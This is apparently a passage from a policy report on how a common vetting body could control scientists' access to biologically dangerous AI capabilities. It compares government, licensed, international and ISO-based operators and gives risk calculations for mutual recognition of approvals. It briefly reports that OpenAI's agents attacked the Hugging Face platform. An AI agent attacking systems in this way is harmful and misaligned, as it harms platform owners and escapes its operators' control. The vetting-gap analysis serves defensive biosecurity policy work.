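A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, has got further. The House passed it in July 2026, as the House Science Committee announced in *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. According to a committee summary, the bill authorises NIST to do measurement research and bring government and industry together on screening standards. Its progress suggests that Congress finds it easier to give NIST a role in setting standards than to impose duties on companies.

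### A British and a European candidate

In Britain, the most likely host is the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Its staff could grade biological capabilities and ask police and security agencies for information that a charity would never see. But the institute has no legal power to make a firm accept its decisions. Britain has taken a similarly light approach to synthetic DNA. Its screening guidance, published in October 2024, covers customers as well as sequences, but Mehta and Hopkins describe it as voluntary and note that, unlike its American counterpart, it isn't tied to research funding.

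The European Commission's AI Office is the natural European candidate, because it already oversees companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It would need national governments to do much of the work, since they hold the police records. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would divide responsibility for DNA screening in the same way, requiring companies across the EU to screen while member states carried out risk-based audits. Penalties could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

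The candidates suit different parts of the work.

| Possible host | What it would do best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| US health agencies | Judge research plans | They also decide on applicants' grants |
| US Commerce Department | Write the standard, grade capabilities and license an operator | Less experience of judging biology projects |
| US national laboratories | Verify users and review technically difficult cases | Their scientists compete with some applicants |
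| UK AI Security Institute | Grade capabilities | No legal power over firms |
| EU AI Office, with national authorities | Enforce a duty to vet across many countries | Each country might check people differently |

### Licensing a private operator

None of these agencies would do the whole job well. A legislature could instead give an agency only the powers that require a government and have a licensed private operator do the daily work. The operator would examine documents, judge research plans and issue approvals. The agency would arrange the record checks, set the conditions of the licence and revoke it if the operator did the work badly. Either could write the standard, though the operator should not do it alone.

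The 2026 bill would let the Secretary hand its split-order service to an independent organisation, which is a small example of this mixed form. Congress could also borrow the bill's methods of supervision, with officials sending the operator false applications at random intervals and reading a sample of its files. The agency could reasonably give a grace period to an operator that had fallen behind with renewals. If the operator had been accepting forged passports, the agency should forbid new approvals but let existing ones stand while it rechecked them.

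The agency would find it hard to drop a sole licensee, just as an AI firm would find it hard to drop a sole operator. The licence could let the agency install a temporary manager, as banking regulators do when a bank fails. With two licensees, applicants refused by one might try the other, so each would need to know about the other's refusals.

The mixed form may also help small AI companies. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules can entrench large DNA companies, which can more easily afford to comply. They favour a larger market in outside screening services, together with public standards from NIST, so that smaller providers don't have to build their own systems. A small AI company could likewise use a licensed operator instead of hiring its own team to check biologists. But Mehta and Hopkins also caution that the government could constrict the market by making outside screening compulsory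 too soon.

### California's new verifiers

California adopted a version of the mixed form for testing AI models on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 is Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

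California's SB 813 concerns private "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems. Before the bill was signed, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. These organisations would need relevant expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, and working groups would help to identify safety standards. The agency must certify verifiers by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

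AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. A state agency could certify the operator of a common vetting body, as under SB 813, and require it to hire its auditor from a public register, as AB 1405 would allow. The auditor could then inspect the operator's confidential files without working for either the operator or an AI firm.

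Neither law would permit this as written, because both deal with evaluating AI and neither sets up a way to vet the people who use it. A verifier might test a few dozen models a year and publish much of what it finds, whereas a vetting operator would make thousands of decisions about named people and keep nearly all of them secret. California also can't give a company it has certified access to federal intelligence files. The state could license an operator to confirm identities and affiliations, but the federal government would have to help with the most serious checks.

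A voluntary scheme needs to reward firms that use it. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have given developers some legal protection in civil cases if a certified body had approved their models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). The later summary from McNerney's office mentions no such protection, so the California law is not a safe precedent for it. Without legal protection or a duty to vet, an AI firm could endorse a licensed operator but still check every applicant itself.

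Even an operator with a state certificate will find it difficult to stay independent of AI firms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR may well have reached the same conclusions if it had paid for the computing itself, but few nonprofits could afford that much. A vetting operator would need far less computing power, and a licensing law could give it a right to the firms' evidence of misuse.

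### Foreign users and frightened scientists

Carter and Butchello heard that some foreign users and developers might find it hard to take part in a platform run by a US national laboratory or another part of the US government. Someone with experience of managed access made a similar point about tools that developers intend to share widely abroad. Carter and Butchello also heard that fear of intimidation or funding cuts could put scientists off any body that passes their names to officials.

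The 2026 bill helps explain the first warning, because it opens with a finding that the United States risks losing its lead in biotechnology to "foreign adversaries". A Chinese virologist could reasonably wonder whether an agency with that mission would judge her project only on safety, and so might a European virologist whose work competed with an American company's.

Foreign scientists who use these models already depend on American companies, which must obey American law. But a scientist who accepts that a court could one day order OpenAI to hand over her data may still refuse to send the US government a full account of her research before she starts.

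A better reply is for governments to check their own residents and accept one another's results. The British authorities would check a scientist in Leeds, for example, and tell an American operator only whether they objected. This would also produce better information, since American records may contain almost nothing about someone who has never lived in the US. But governments would have to trust one another's police, and a scientist whose own government was persecuting her would be worse off. A treaty body might handle such cases more fairly.

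The fear of funding cuts applies to American researchers as well. It would be strongest if NIH ran the body. A licensed private operator would reduce it by keeping the research plan and sending the agency only a name. Congress could also forbid officials to use vetting files in grant decisions. The 2026 bill has a weaker safeguard. It exempts some customer information from public records requests, which would keep the file from journalists and competitors but not from other government departments.

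A few of Carter and Butchello's participants suggested linking the monitoring of biological AI tools to law enforcement when warranted. Police should hear about a user who seems to be making a weapon. But if they could also search the files of everyone who had asked to study a dangerous virus, honest virologists would have good reason not to apply. The law would need to set a threshold for disclosure, and should preferably require a judge's approval except in an emergency.

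### Political change and delay

American DNA screening policy shows how unstable a government scheme can be. The 2024 framework grew out of an executive order by President Biden. President Trump withdrew the order, which left the framework's standing in doubt. In May 2025 he ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Mehta and Hopkins found that the office had still not done so in March 2026, about seven months after the deadline.

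From 13 October 2026, a new standard requires DNA companies to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on an official list. The guidance on how to do this was also late, and had still not appeared on 2 October, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). An AI firm could not build its access programme around a vetting office with similar delays.

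A statute would last longer than an executive order because a new president could not revoke it without Congress. Congress could also fund several years of vetting in advance. Neither measure would fully protect applicants from politics, because even without changing the law, an administration could appoint a director who delayed applications from a field it disliked.

The two parties agree more about DNA screening than about most subjects. Both the Biden and Trump administrations supported it, and Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions in the four years from 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The disruption came from staff shortages and changes of method, which suggests a government body could survive a change of president but might not work well for a year or two afterwards.

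The bill would make Commerce review its regulations at least every two years, which may be too infrequent to keep up with AI models. Congress could put only the basic duties in the statute and let the standard-setter decide which checks each new capability requires. Even if the rules change slowly, Congress could speed up decisions by setting a deadline for each application. If the agency missed it, the applicant should get an explanation from a person and perhaps temporary access to less dangerous features. Automatic approval would be reckless because the hardest cases would be the most likely to miss the deadline.

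### The right to contest a refusal

Record checks would flag innocent people, who might share a name with someone else or have an old accusation against them that led nowhere. Suppose 10,000 scientists apply, two of them are dangerous, and the check catches one of the two while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If the agency refused everyone flagged, it would stop one dangerous person and damage the work of about 100 honest ones, so it should investigate flagged applicants further instead of refusing them automatically.

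Critics of a government operator rightly worry that an official blacklist could harm a researcher's career. A refusal by a private operator can do similar harm, and it leaves the applicant with less redress. A US agency generally has to follow its own published rules, give reasons and defend its decision if the applicant goes to court. For someone wrongly refused, this may be the best argument for involving the government.

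Exercising such rights takes time and money, and the rights are weakest where the state's evidence is secret. American courts may also give little protection to foreigners living abroad.

Another uncertainty with the mixed form is that a court might treat a licensed operator's refusal as a private business decision and decline to review it. The licensing law should settle this in advance, for example by giving every refused applicant an appeal to an independent tribunal that can see secret evidence and order the operator to reconsider. The tribunal should also be able to order a correction to the record that caused the refusal, or the applicant will face the same objection when she renews.

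## An international organisation as operator

Foreign scientists who would hesitate to send their research plans to an American agency might send them to an organisation in which their own government has a seat. A Chinese AI developer would also be more likely to honour that organisation's approvals than those of the US Commerce Department. The organisation's member states could agree by treaty to answer its requests for record checks, so it would not have to negotiate with each police force separately.

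Intergovernmental organisations also have legal advantages that IBBIS, a private foundation, lacks. National courts generally cannot seize their files or hear lawsuits against them. Officials in a scientist's own country could not legally obtain her application unless the organisation gave it to them, and one mistaken approval would be unlikely to ruin the operator. But a refused applicant couldn't sue either, so the treaty would have to create a tribunal to hear her case.

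Smallpox research provides a small precedent. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the live virus. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee reviews their proposed research, and WHO recommends that other laboratories get its permission before obtaining long pieces of the virus's DNA. States have thus accepted that an international organisation can influence who may study something exceptionally dangerous. However, WHO receives few such requests, whereas a common vetting body could receive thousands of applications, many from individuals.

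### The existing organisations

Besides WHO, the most likely candidates are INTERPOL, the small secretariat of the Biological Weapons Convention and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). To decide whether individual researchers get access, any of them would need a mandate, suitable staff, money and the consent of states.

WHO has the most scientific expertise and a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, but that budget is about a fifth less than it first proposed, and in late 2025 it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026. Except on smallpox, it advises governments and does not decide what particular scientists may do, so its members would have to give it a new power and new money. American consent would be even harder to get. The United States says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another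 deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, a partisan source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still rely on WHO's approvals, but the US government would probably object the first time WHO approved someone from a country the United States considers hostile.

INTERPOL, the police organisation with 196 member countries, has information that the other candidates lack. It already lets some private companies, including airlines, check customers' passports against its database of lost and stolen documents, and a vetting operator could ask for the same service. But INTERPOL mostly knows what national police choose to tell it, so a search of its files might well miss an investigation they haven't shared. Some governments have also used its wanted-person notices to pursue dissidents abroad. The independent commission that hears complaints about INTERPOL's files would be a useful model for appeals.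 INTERPOL's roughly one thousand staff help police forces cooperate, and few of them could judge a research plan in virology.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, is the treaty closest to this subject. Its Implementation Support Unit in Geneva has four posts. The staff organise meetings, collect countries' annual declarations and help members carry out the treaty. If they did nothing but review applications, at the three hours each assumed earlier, they could review about 2,200 a year.

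The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, an agreed way to check whether its members obey it. Negotiators spent years drafting one, but the United States rejected the text in 2001. The equivalent treaty on chemical weapons has an organisation in The Hague that employs about 500 people and inspects factories. Biology has no equivalent inspectorate that could take on vetting research institutes. A vetting body would also have to rely on someone else's word that a laboratory is what it claims to be. If a military institute applied under a civilian name and its government vouched for it, no international inspector would have the right to visit and check.

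In 2022 the Convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification on its agenda, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal, and there is no sign that it has agreed on a package of measures. In 2020 Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed something more ambitious, an International Agency for Biological Safety based on the Convention and accountable to the UN Security Council. The agency does not exist yet, and if it answered to the Council, the permanent members might be able to protect their own institutes from it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, mention inadequate funding and weak enforcement among the difficulties of international committees that have tried to write guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology.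 An operator would need far more money and power than those committees.

### Whether states will let anyone identify scientists

Since July 2025, WHO's members have been unable to agree on whether scientists must register before viewing a pathogen's genetic sequence, a much simpler question than whether a scientist is trustworthy. The dispute concerns an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), the last piece of the Pandemic Agreement they adopted in May 2025. The annex would govern how countries share dangerous pathogens and their sequences, and how they share the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

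African countries proposed the stricter scheme. Under *The Federated Model* (2026), everyone would register once, accept a data access agreement and receive a single credential for the whole system. Nobody would have anonymous access. Penalties for users would run from a warning to suspension of the credential. The sequences would stay on computers chosen by the country that supplied them, where scientists could run analyses and take away only the results. A certification board would approve the organisations that host the data. WHO would operate the central index, but the agreement's member states would write the rules. This division between operator and standard-setter is close to what a common vetting body needs.

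The European Union countered with *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), which combines open databases with databases that require registration. Users would have to register only if the country supplying the data required it, but everyone would click to accept terms of use. Countries could also keep sharing pathogens outside the system. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* that the EU's developed-country allies backed this version. Buder (2026) wrote in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the July talks ended without agreement on either model.

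Opponents of registration say it would slow research and make it harder for databases to work together, according to *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), a summary written for the negotiators. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that tying access to benefit-sharing obstructs the scientific collaboration that produces vaccines quickly. He would impose benefit-sharing obligations when a manufacturer seeks authorisation to sell its product, because governments have reliable power over the manufacturer at that point.

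On the other side, Bangladesh told the negotiators that nobody can trace how data is used without registering the users, as Third World Network reported. *Open access or open extraction*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, adds that many repositories already verify identities and still serve tens of thousands of researchers. The EU itself requires researchers to register and obtain permits under its 2025 law on health data, as Schouten (2026) describes in *Registration for Secondary Use Data Access under the European Health Data Space*.

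In July the managers of several databases came to Geneva to explain what was technically possible. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026), in *WHO*, report that the managers of the big public databases objected to being asked to police their users, but several delegates left convinced that registration was practical. The article comes from Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the developing countries, and relies largely on unnamed diplomats. According to the article, the managers of every database except GISAID, which covers influenza and coronaviruses, suggested using AI to search patents, publications and regulatory documents for signs that somebody had used a sequence. They later conceded that this would be difficult. It would also come too late for biosecurity, because these records appear only after a sequence has been used, and someone making a weapon would not apply for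 a patent.

The latest round of talks on the PABS annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that negotiators announced significant progress and scheduled three more sessions for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives the new target as May 2027, a year after the original deadline. African countries had again asked to discuss their model at the start of the round, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

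The talks don't rule out states letting an international body identify scientists. In December 2025, more than 80 countries with about three-quarters of the world's population presented standard contracts for people who receive pathogens and sequences, according to Ramakrishnan and Shashikant. Most of the resistance comes from a few rich countries, and much of it concerns the contract to share vaccines or money that would follow registration. These countries are also defending databases that anyone can use today, whereas a common check for AI models would only replace checks that the firms already impose.

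The talks are stronger evidence about how quickly governments can agree and how much they would ask WHO to do. After 16 months, they had not settled who must log in. Neither model would have WHO judge whether a scientist's project makes sense, which is the hardest part of vetting. WHO's powers over users are also uncertain. Its secretariat told negotiators that "legally binding" terms might have consequences only under WHO's own rules, not in national courts.

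### What happened when GISAID suspended scientists

GISAID opened in 2008, after Indonesia and some other countries had become reluctant to share bird flu samples for fear that foreign companies would profit from them. As a compromise, it let scientists everywhere see the data but required them to say who they were. According to Carter and Butchello, a user must register with an institutional email address and accept the terms of use. The terms require users to credit the laboratories that supplied the sequences and forbid them to pass the data on. GISAID does not assess users' research plans, so its check is about as light as the lightest in the NTI scheme.

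Under these rules, GISAID collected more than 15 million coronavirus sequences from almost every country in the world. This is the best practical evidence for a global gatekeeper, because governments that distrusted open databases contributed to one that identified its users, and a great many scientists put up with registering.

GISAID's governance is less encouraging. It is a private initiative backed by a German association, and governments do not control it, although several have supported it. In 2023 the journal *Science* reported that outsiders had trouble finding out who made GISAID's decisions, and that some researchers had lost access without understanding why.

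The best-known dispute came in March of that year. Chinese researchers had uploaded sequences from the Wuhan market linked to many of the first known COVID-19 cases, and an international group of scientists found and analysed them. GISAID suspended the group's access, saying they had broken its terms by publishing an analysis of data that the Chinese team was still preparing to publish. The scientists replied that they had offered to collaborate and had followed the rules. GISAID later restored their access.

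GISAID judged a dispute between some of its users and a contributor whose data it needed, and the users could not appeal to an outside body. An international vetting body would be in a similar position whenever a government it relied on for record checks complained about a scientist. The complaint might really be about credit for a discovery or embarrassing findings. The body should be able to suspend a user immediately when it has evidence of danger, but in any other dispute the user should keep access until an independent reviewer has heard both sides.

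GISAID may yet play a part in WHO's scheme. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant report that it showed negotiators a "PABS Access Token" to help them identify users. If WHO accepted the token, a private organisation would still control daily access to the states' international system, and the states would need to decide how to handle appeals before the system opened.

### ISO can write the rules but would not run the checks

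ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and its committees of experts write standards. ISO 20688-2, the standard on synthetic genes mentioned earlier, covers the screening of orders and customers, but ISO does not do the screening or check that companies comply. A company that wants proof of compliance hires an independent certifier, and national accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent.

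Researcher vetting could work the same way. An ISO standard could list the evidence that an operator must collect, how long it may keep the files, how quickly it must answer and how it must handle appeals. Auditors could certify an operator in Boston, Geneva or Singapore against the same text. ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for organisations that certify people's professional competence, already includes requirements on impartiality and appeals. It would need additions for vetting, because a competent virologist may still be dangerous.

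An ISO standard for vetting is feasible within a few years. It needs no treaty or international police powers, and ISO has already got competing gene synthesis companies and national delegations to agree on a related subject. But a standard usually takes about three years to write, and nobody has to follow it until a law, a customer or a firm relying on the vetting requires it. Three years is too long for a list of dangerous AI capabilities, so the ISO standard should cover procedure, and a faster standard-setter should decide which capabilities need which checks.

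A new intergovernmental operator looks unlikely this decade. No existing candidate has the mandate, and the states that would have to grant one are still arguing about registration. A private or licensed operator could provide some of the same benefits sooner by following an ISO standard, checking passports through INTERPOL and inviting WHO to nominate members of its appeals panel. If WHO's members adopt the African countries' single credential in 2027, the operator could also accept it as evidence of identity, though it would still have to judge each scientist's purpose itself.

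## Why competing firms refuse one another's approvals

No AI firm appears to have offered its approvals to another, so "refuse" is slightly too strong a word. Nor has any firm said publicly why it would turn them down. The reasons given here come from the firms' contracts and conduct, from DNA companies that have faced the same choice for longer, and in places from inference.

Contracts are a minor reason firms refuse one another's approvals, and one that is easier to deal with than the others. Under OpenAI's biology terms, a customer may use the models only for the research described in its application, must report any answer that stops being true, and may have to produce more documents at any time. The customer makes these promises to OpenAI, so OpenAI would not have them from a vaccine institute that Anthropic had approved. The institute could easily fix this by signing OpenAI's terms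 while a common vetting body did the checking.

### Documented reasons and inferred ones

An approval strict enough for one firm's model may be too weak for another's. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes how the firms' assessments of their own models differ. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biology and chemistry, while Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level. Each firm uses its own scale, so Gemini may be less dangerous, or Google may set its critical level higher. Either way, Anthropic would have reason to doubt an approval that Google had issued with Gemini in mind. The assessments are documented, but it is an inference that these differences would lead a firm to reject another's approval.

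Firms also differ in how cautious they are. Marshall and her co-authors, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, wrote 398 questions about risky biology that a model should refuse to answer for the general public, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. They put all 542 questions to 52 language models. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the risky questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. In a second run on 2 July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.5%, Grok 4.20 68.0% and GPT-5.5 52.3%. In the first run, weeks earlier, Gemini had refused only 45.5% and GPT-5.5 67.2%, so GPT-5.5 went from refusing more than Gemini to refusing less. A firm that relied on a rival's judgement would risk that judgement changing considerably within weeks.

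The benchmark tests how models treat strangers, so it is only indirect evidence about how firms vet researchers. DNA synthesis companies provide more direct evidence. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance issued in 2024 by the US government, the British government, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and ISO. Under all four, companies should verify every customer's identity and examine anyone who orders a dangerous sequence more closely. For those orders, only the British and IGSC guidance calls for government identification, and only the American and British guidance has companies ask about the institution's biosafety officer. A company that followed the British guidance would therefore find gaps in a file compiled under ISO's. The paper concludes that the standards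 are not yet uniform enough for anyone to certify a company's customer screening.

It is safe to infer that firms also fear bad publicity. If an attacker passed Google's vetting and used Claude to make a weapon, the headlines would be about Claude. When the Irish Times reported on a University of Cambridge study of Boko Haram militants who used AI tools, it named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. In the same article, David Relman warned that "one screw-up" would destroy the public's remaining trust in science. If he is right, a rival's mistake would hurt every firm, so each should want its rivals to vet well. But it still has no reason to open its own models to people they approved by mistake. The risk of lawsuits from victims also gives firms a reason to refuse one another's approvals.

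Firms also don't want competitors to know who their customers are. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), which grew out of workshops with the industry, found that DNA companies are reluctant to share customer information and that IGSC members very rarely use the consortium's mechanism for sharing it. AI firms probably feel the same about their drug-company customers.

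Letting firms see only whether an approval is valid, as suggested earlier, would remove much of this objection. *Know Your Researcher Bio* (Chew, 2026) describes a prototype along these lines, built at a hackathon. Its signed digital credential shows each firm a pseudonym, the kind of access approved and the expiry date, but never the underlying file. Chew tested the prototype only on invented applicants, so the test is evidence that the software can work but little evidence of whether firms would trust it.

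The last reason is that easy access helps sell a product. EBRC writes that DNA companies have "a negative financial incentive" to investigate customers thoroughly, because the work cuts their margins and may annoy the customer. It adds that honest customers might avoid a company known for reporting people to the FBI. Carter and colleagues report that some companies that tested IBBIS customer forms worried the word "legitimacy" would offend customers. Nobody has published similar evidence about AI firms. But a firm that approves biologists in a day has an advantage over one that takes a month, and it would lose that advantage if its rival could use the same approvals. The slower firm would gain from sharing, so this reason would not lead both firms to oppose a common check.

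The DNA industry provides a counterexample. The German companies that drafted an early code of conduct agreed that biosecurity "was not an area of competition", according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology, and promised to pool resources for a screening system. But while they planned to share the system, each company would presumably still have made its own decisions about customers.

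DNA companies do accept some outside judgements. Under IBBIS's guidance, a company need not assess a customer's planned use if a biosafety officer at her institution has approved the work. When a company sells through a reseller, it may rely on the reseller to check who will use the DNA. AI firms do the same when they let an approved organisation choose its own users. In these cases the firm relies on a customer or a trading partner, not on a competitor. Firms should therefore be more willing to accept approvals from an operator that sells no AI models than from a rival.

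### When relying on an approval pays

Consider a firm deciding whether to accept someone else's approval or repeat the check. It gains by relying only if

saving per applicant > added chance of a catastrophic mistake × cost of that mistake to the firm.

Suppose that repeating a check costs a firm $14 and that a catastrophic mistake would cost it $1 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation. Relying on another firm's approval is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 1.4 in 100 million per applicant ($14 divided by $1 billion).

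With 10,000 applicants, the firm would save $140,000 and could tolerate a total added chance of disaster of about 1.4 in 10,000. No one can measure the quality of vetting that finely, so the firm would have to accept an unknown extra risk of disaster to save less than the cost of one more reviewer. The saving may also shrink. Carter and colleagues cite research in which AI models with access to publication and sanctions databases checked customers as accurately as human experts at roughly a tenth of the cost. If a check cost $1.40, the tolerable added chance per applicant would fall to 1.4 in a billion.

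The added chance of a catastrophe from relying on another checker is the product of three quantities: the share of applicants who are attackers, how much more often the other checker approves attackers, and the chance that an admitted attacker will cause a catastrophe he could not have caused without the model. Suppose the firm's own staff approve 2% of attackers, the other checker approves 3%, and one admitted attacker in 100 succeeds because of the model.

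| Share of applicants who are attackers | Added chance of catastrophe per applicant | Expected cost of relying | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | $1 | $14 |
| 1 in about 7,000 | 1.4 in 100 million | $14 | $14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | $100 | $14 |

The firm should rely on the other firm's approval in the first row's case but not in the last
row's. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because nobody knows how many attackers apply. A cautious firm will probably assume the worst, especially since an employee who recommended relying on the approval would get little credit for the saving and all the blame for a disaster.

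The calculation includes only the firm's own loss. An epidemic could cost the public far more than $1 billion, but a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. If the total harm were $1 trillion, a $14 saving would justify an added chance of only 1.4 in 100 billion. So even a firm that calculated its own risk correctly could sometimes be more willing to rely on other firms' approvals than is good for the public.

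Saving the cost of its own checks is therefore not enough reason for a firm to accept outside approvals. Extra business would be a stronger incentive. But even if quick access brought in an average profit of $1,000 per applicant, the added risk the firm could tolerate would rise only to about one in a million, which is still much too small for anyone to demonstrate.

But the added chance can be negative if a common vetting body lets through fewer attackers than the firm's own staff do. Relying on the body then reduces the firm's risk, and the firm should do so even if it saves nothing. A common body might manage this with specialist reviewers, access to police checks or the ability to spot applications that one person has made under several names. An operator that wants firms to accept its approvals should focus on proving that its checks are better than the firms' own, because being cheaper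 will not be enough.

### The weakest approver

Mutual recognition creates a problem even if every firm is equally careful. Suppose five firms each vet researchers, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving a determined impostor. If all five accept one another's approvals, the impostor can apply to each in turn and needs only one approval to be accepted by all of them.

Each firm has a 98% chance of turning him away, so the chance that all five do is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. Each firm's exposure to him has therefore risen almost fivefold, from 2% to 9.6%, though none has changed its standards.

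Without mutual recognition, he could still apply to all five firms, and would have the same 9.6% chance of getting into at least one firm's models. But recognition raises the average number of firms he gets into from 0.1 to 0.48, because one approval gives him access to all five. That matters if one firm's model is much more capable than the rest, because he can then reach it through whichever firm is easiest to deceive.

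Unequal standards make mutual recognition riskier. If four firms wrongly approve 2% of impostors and a fifth approves 20%, an impostor who applies to all five has about a 26% chance of getting in under mutual recognition. The four careful firms would do better to refuse the fifth's approvals, as browser makers can refuse a careless certificate authority's certificates, but they would first have to find out that the fifth was careless. Each firm should make this decision for itself, since a joint refusal might raise competition-law questions.

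A common vetting body gives the impostor only one check to pass. If it errs 2% of the time, he has a 2% chance of getting access to all five firms' models, and the average number he can access returns to 0.1. Each firm faces the same risk as when it vetted him alone. But the body has to keep track of whom it has refused, because an impostor who could return with four more false identities and get a fresh, independent decision each time would have the same 9.6% chance as before.

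With a common vetting body, one corrupt reviewer or one flaw in the procedure would let an attacker into every firm at once. Five separate systems are unlikely to share a corrupt employee, but they may well share a flaw if all five firms hire the same commercial service to check passports.

The 9.6% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the firms' errors are independent. That assumption is close to the worst case, since the figure would be 10% if the errors never coincided. If all five firms accepted exactly the same forgeries, an impostor rejected by one would be rejected by all, and mutual recognition would leave the chance at 2%. The true figure is probably in between, because the firms look at much the same documents but different people read them. If half of each firm's 2% error came from forgeries that fool every firm and half from its own independent mistakes, the impostor's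 chance would be about 6%.

Repeating a common vetting body's check adds less security when the firm and the body tend to make the same errors. Suppose the body and then OpenAI each miss 2% of impostors. If their errors are independent, only 0.04% of impostors get past both. If OpenAI reviews the same employment letters and makes the same mistakes, 2% still get through, and the second check only delays honest scientists. A firm that insists on checking again should look at something the body did not, such as how the applicant has used its models before.

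### Degrees of reliance

A firm can rely on the common vetting body to at least four different degrees, so it does not have to choose between ignoring the body and accepting everything it decides.

| Degree | What the firm takes from the body | What the firm still does |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Verified documents and facts, such as a confirmed passport | Decides whether the evidence is good enough, and makes every judgement |
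| Identity accepted | The finding that the applicant is who she says and works where she says | Judges her purpose and decides |
| Approvals accepted for lower-risk tools | The whole decision for those tools | Vets her itself for the most dangerous capabilities |
| Approvals accepted fully | Every vetting decision | Confirms that the approval is still valid and monitors her use |

Sharing evidence means a researcher does not have to gather the same documents repeatedly, but it may not save her much time because each firm still reviews them. It also sends her file to every firm. This level of cooperation suits a vetting body without a track record, or a firm whose lawyers will not yet accept anything more.

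An AI firm can accept an identity check done elsewhere without much difficulty. Companies in other industries already buy identity checks from commercial services, and Carter and colleagues suggest attaching a verified identity to a scientist's ORCID record so that she can use it with different DNA companies. They propose a common standard that specifies what a company must verify but lets the evidence vary by country. AI firms could agree on such a standard without agreeing on how dangerous each model is.

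Purpose is harder to judge. DNA companies told Carter and colleagues that customers often describe their plans only as "research purposes". At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess orders involving several pathogens and came away with new respect for professional screeners. Specialists at a common vetting body would probably judge a virology project better than a small team at an AI firm would. The firm may still want to judge purpose itself, since only it knows exactly what its model can do. As a workable compromise, the body's virologists could report whether the project makes sense, and the firm could decide whether the project needs that model.

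The third degree follows from the reliance calculation. If the worst plausible misuse of a tool would cost the firm $1 million instead of $1 billion, a $14 saving justifies an added chance of misuse of 1.4 in 100,000, a thousand times more than before. The categories in *BioTIER* suggest where to draw the line. *BioTIER* would open most dual-use biology, such as general methods for engineering viruses, to verified scientists. It would close a much narrower set of topics to almost everyone, with extra vetting for biosecurity specialists who need to test what knowledge of them remains in a model. Firms could accept the body's approvals for the first group and keep their own checks for the second.

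Full acceptance requires much more trust. EBRC's workshop participants discussed a close equivalent, in which companies would skip their own legitimacy checks on DNA customers certified by a third party. Some objected that a list of privileged customers would be a prime target for phishing, in which thieves trick people into handing over their passwords. Others feared the arrangement would favour well-funded laboratories, and some preferred a "zero trust" approach. Phishing would do more harm as more firms relied on the same approval, because one stolen login would open more models. Firms could limit the damage by each requiring a separate login, even if they shared the same approval.

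Despite the objections, a group led by SecureDNA went on to explore a credential of this kind. Its certification system combines biosafety officers' approvals with sequence screening, and Carter and colleagues describe it as a pilot.

Firms need not all rely on the body to the same degree. In Chew's prototype, each firm applies its own rules to the shared credential and can admit the applicant, refuse her or send her to a human reviewer. A firm could also start by accepting the body's identity checks but, for a year, make its own judgement of each applicant's purpose alongside the body's. If the body approved 500 applicants and the firm would have refused six of them, the two could review those six files together, and the firm would learn more about the body's judgement than it could from promotional material.

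### Covert test applicants

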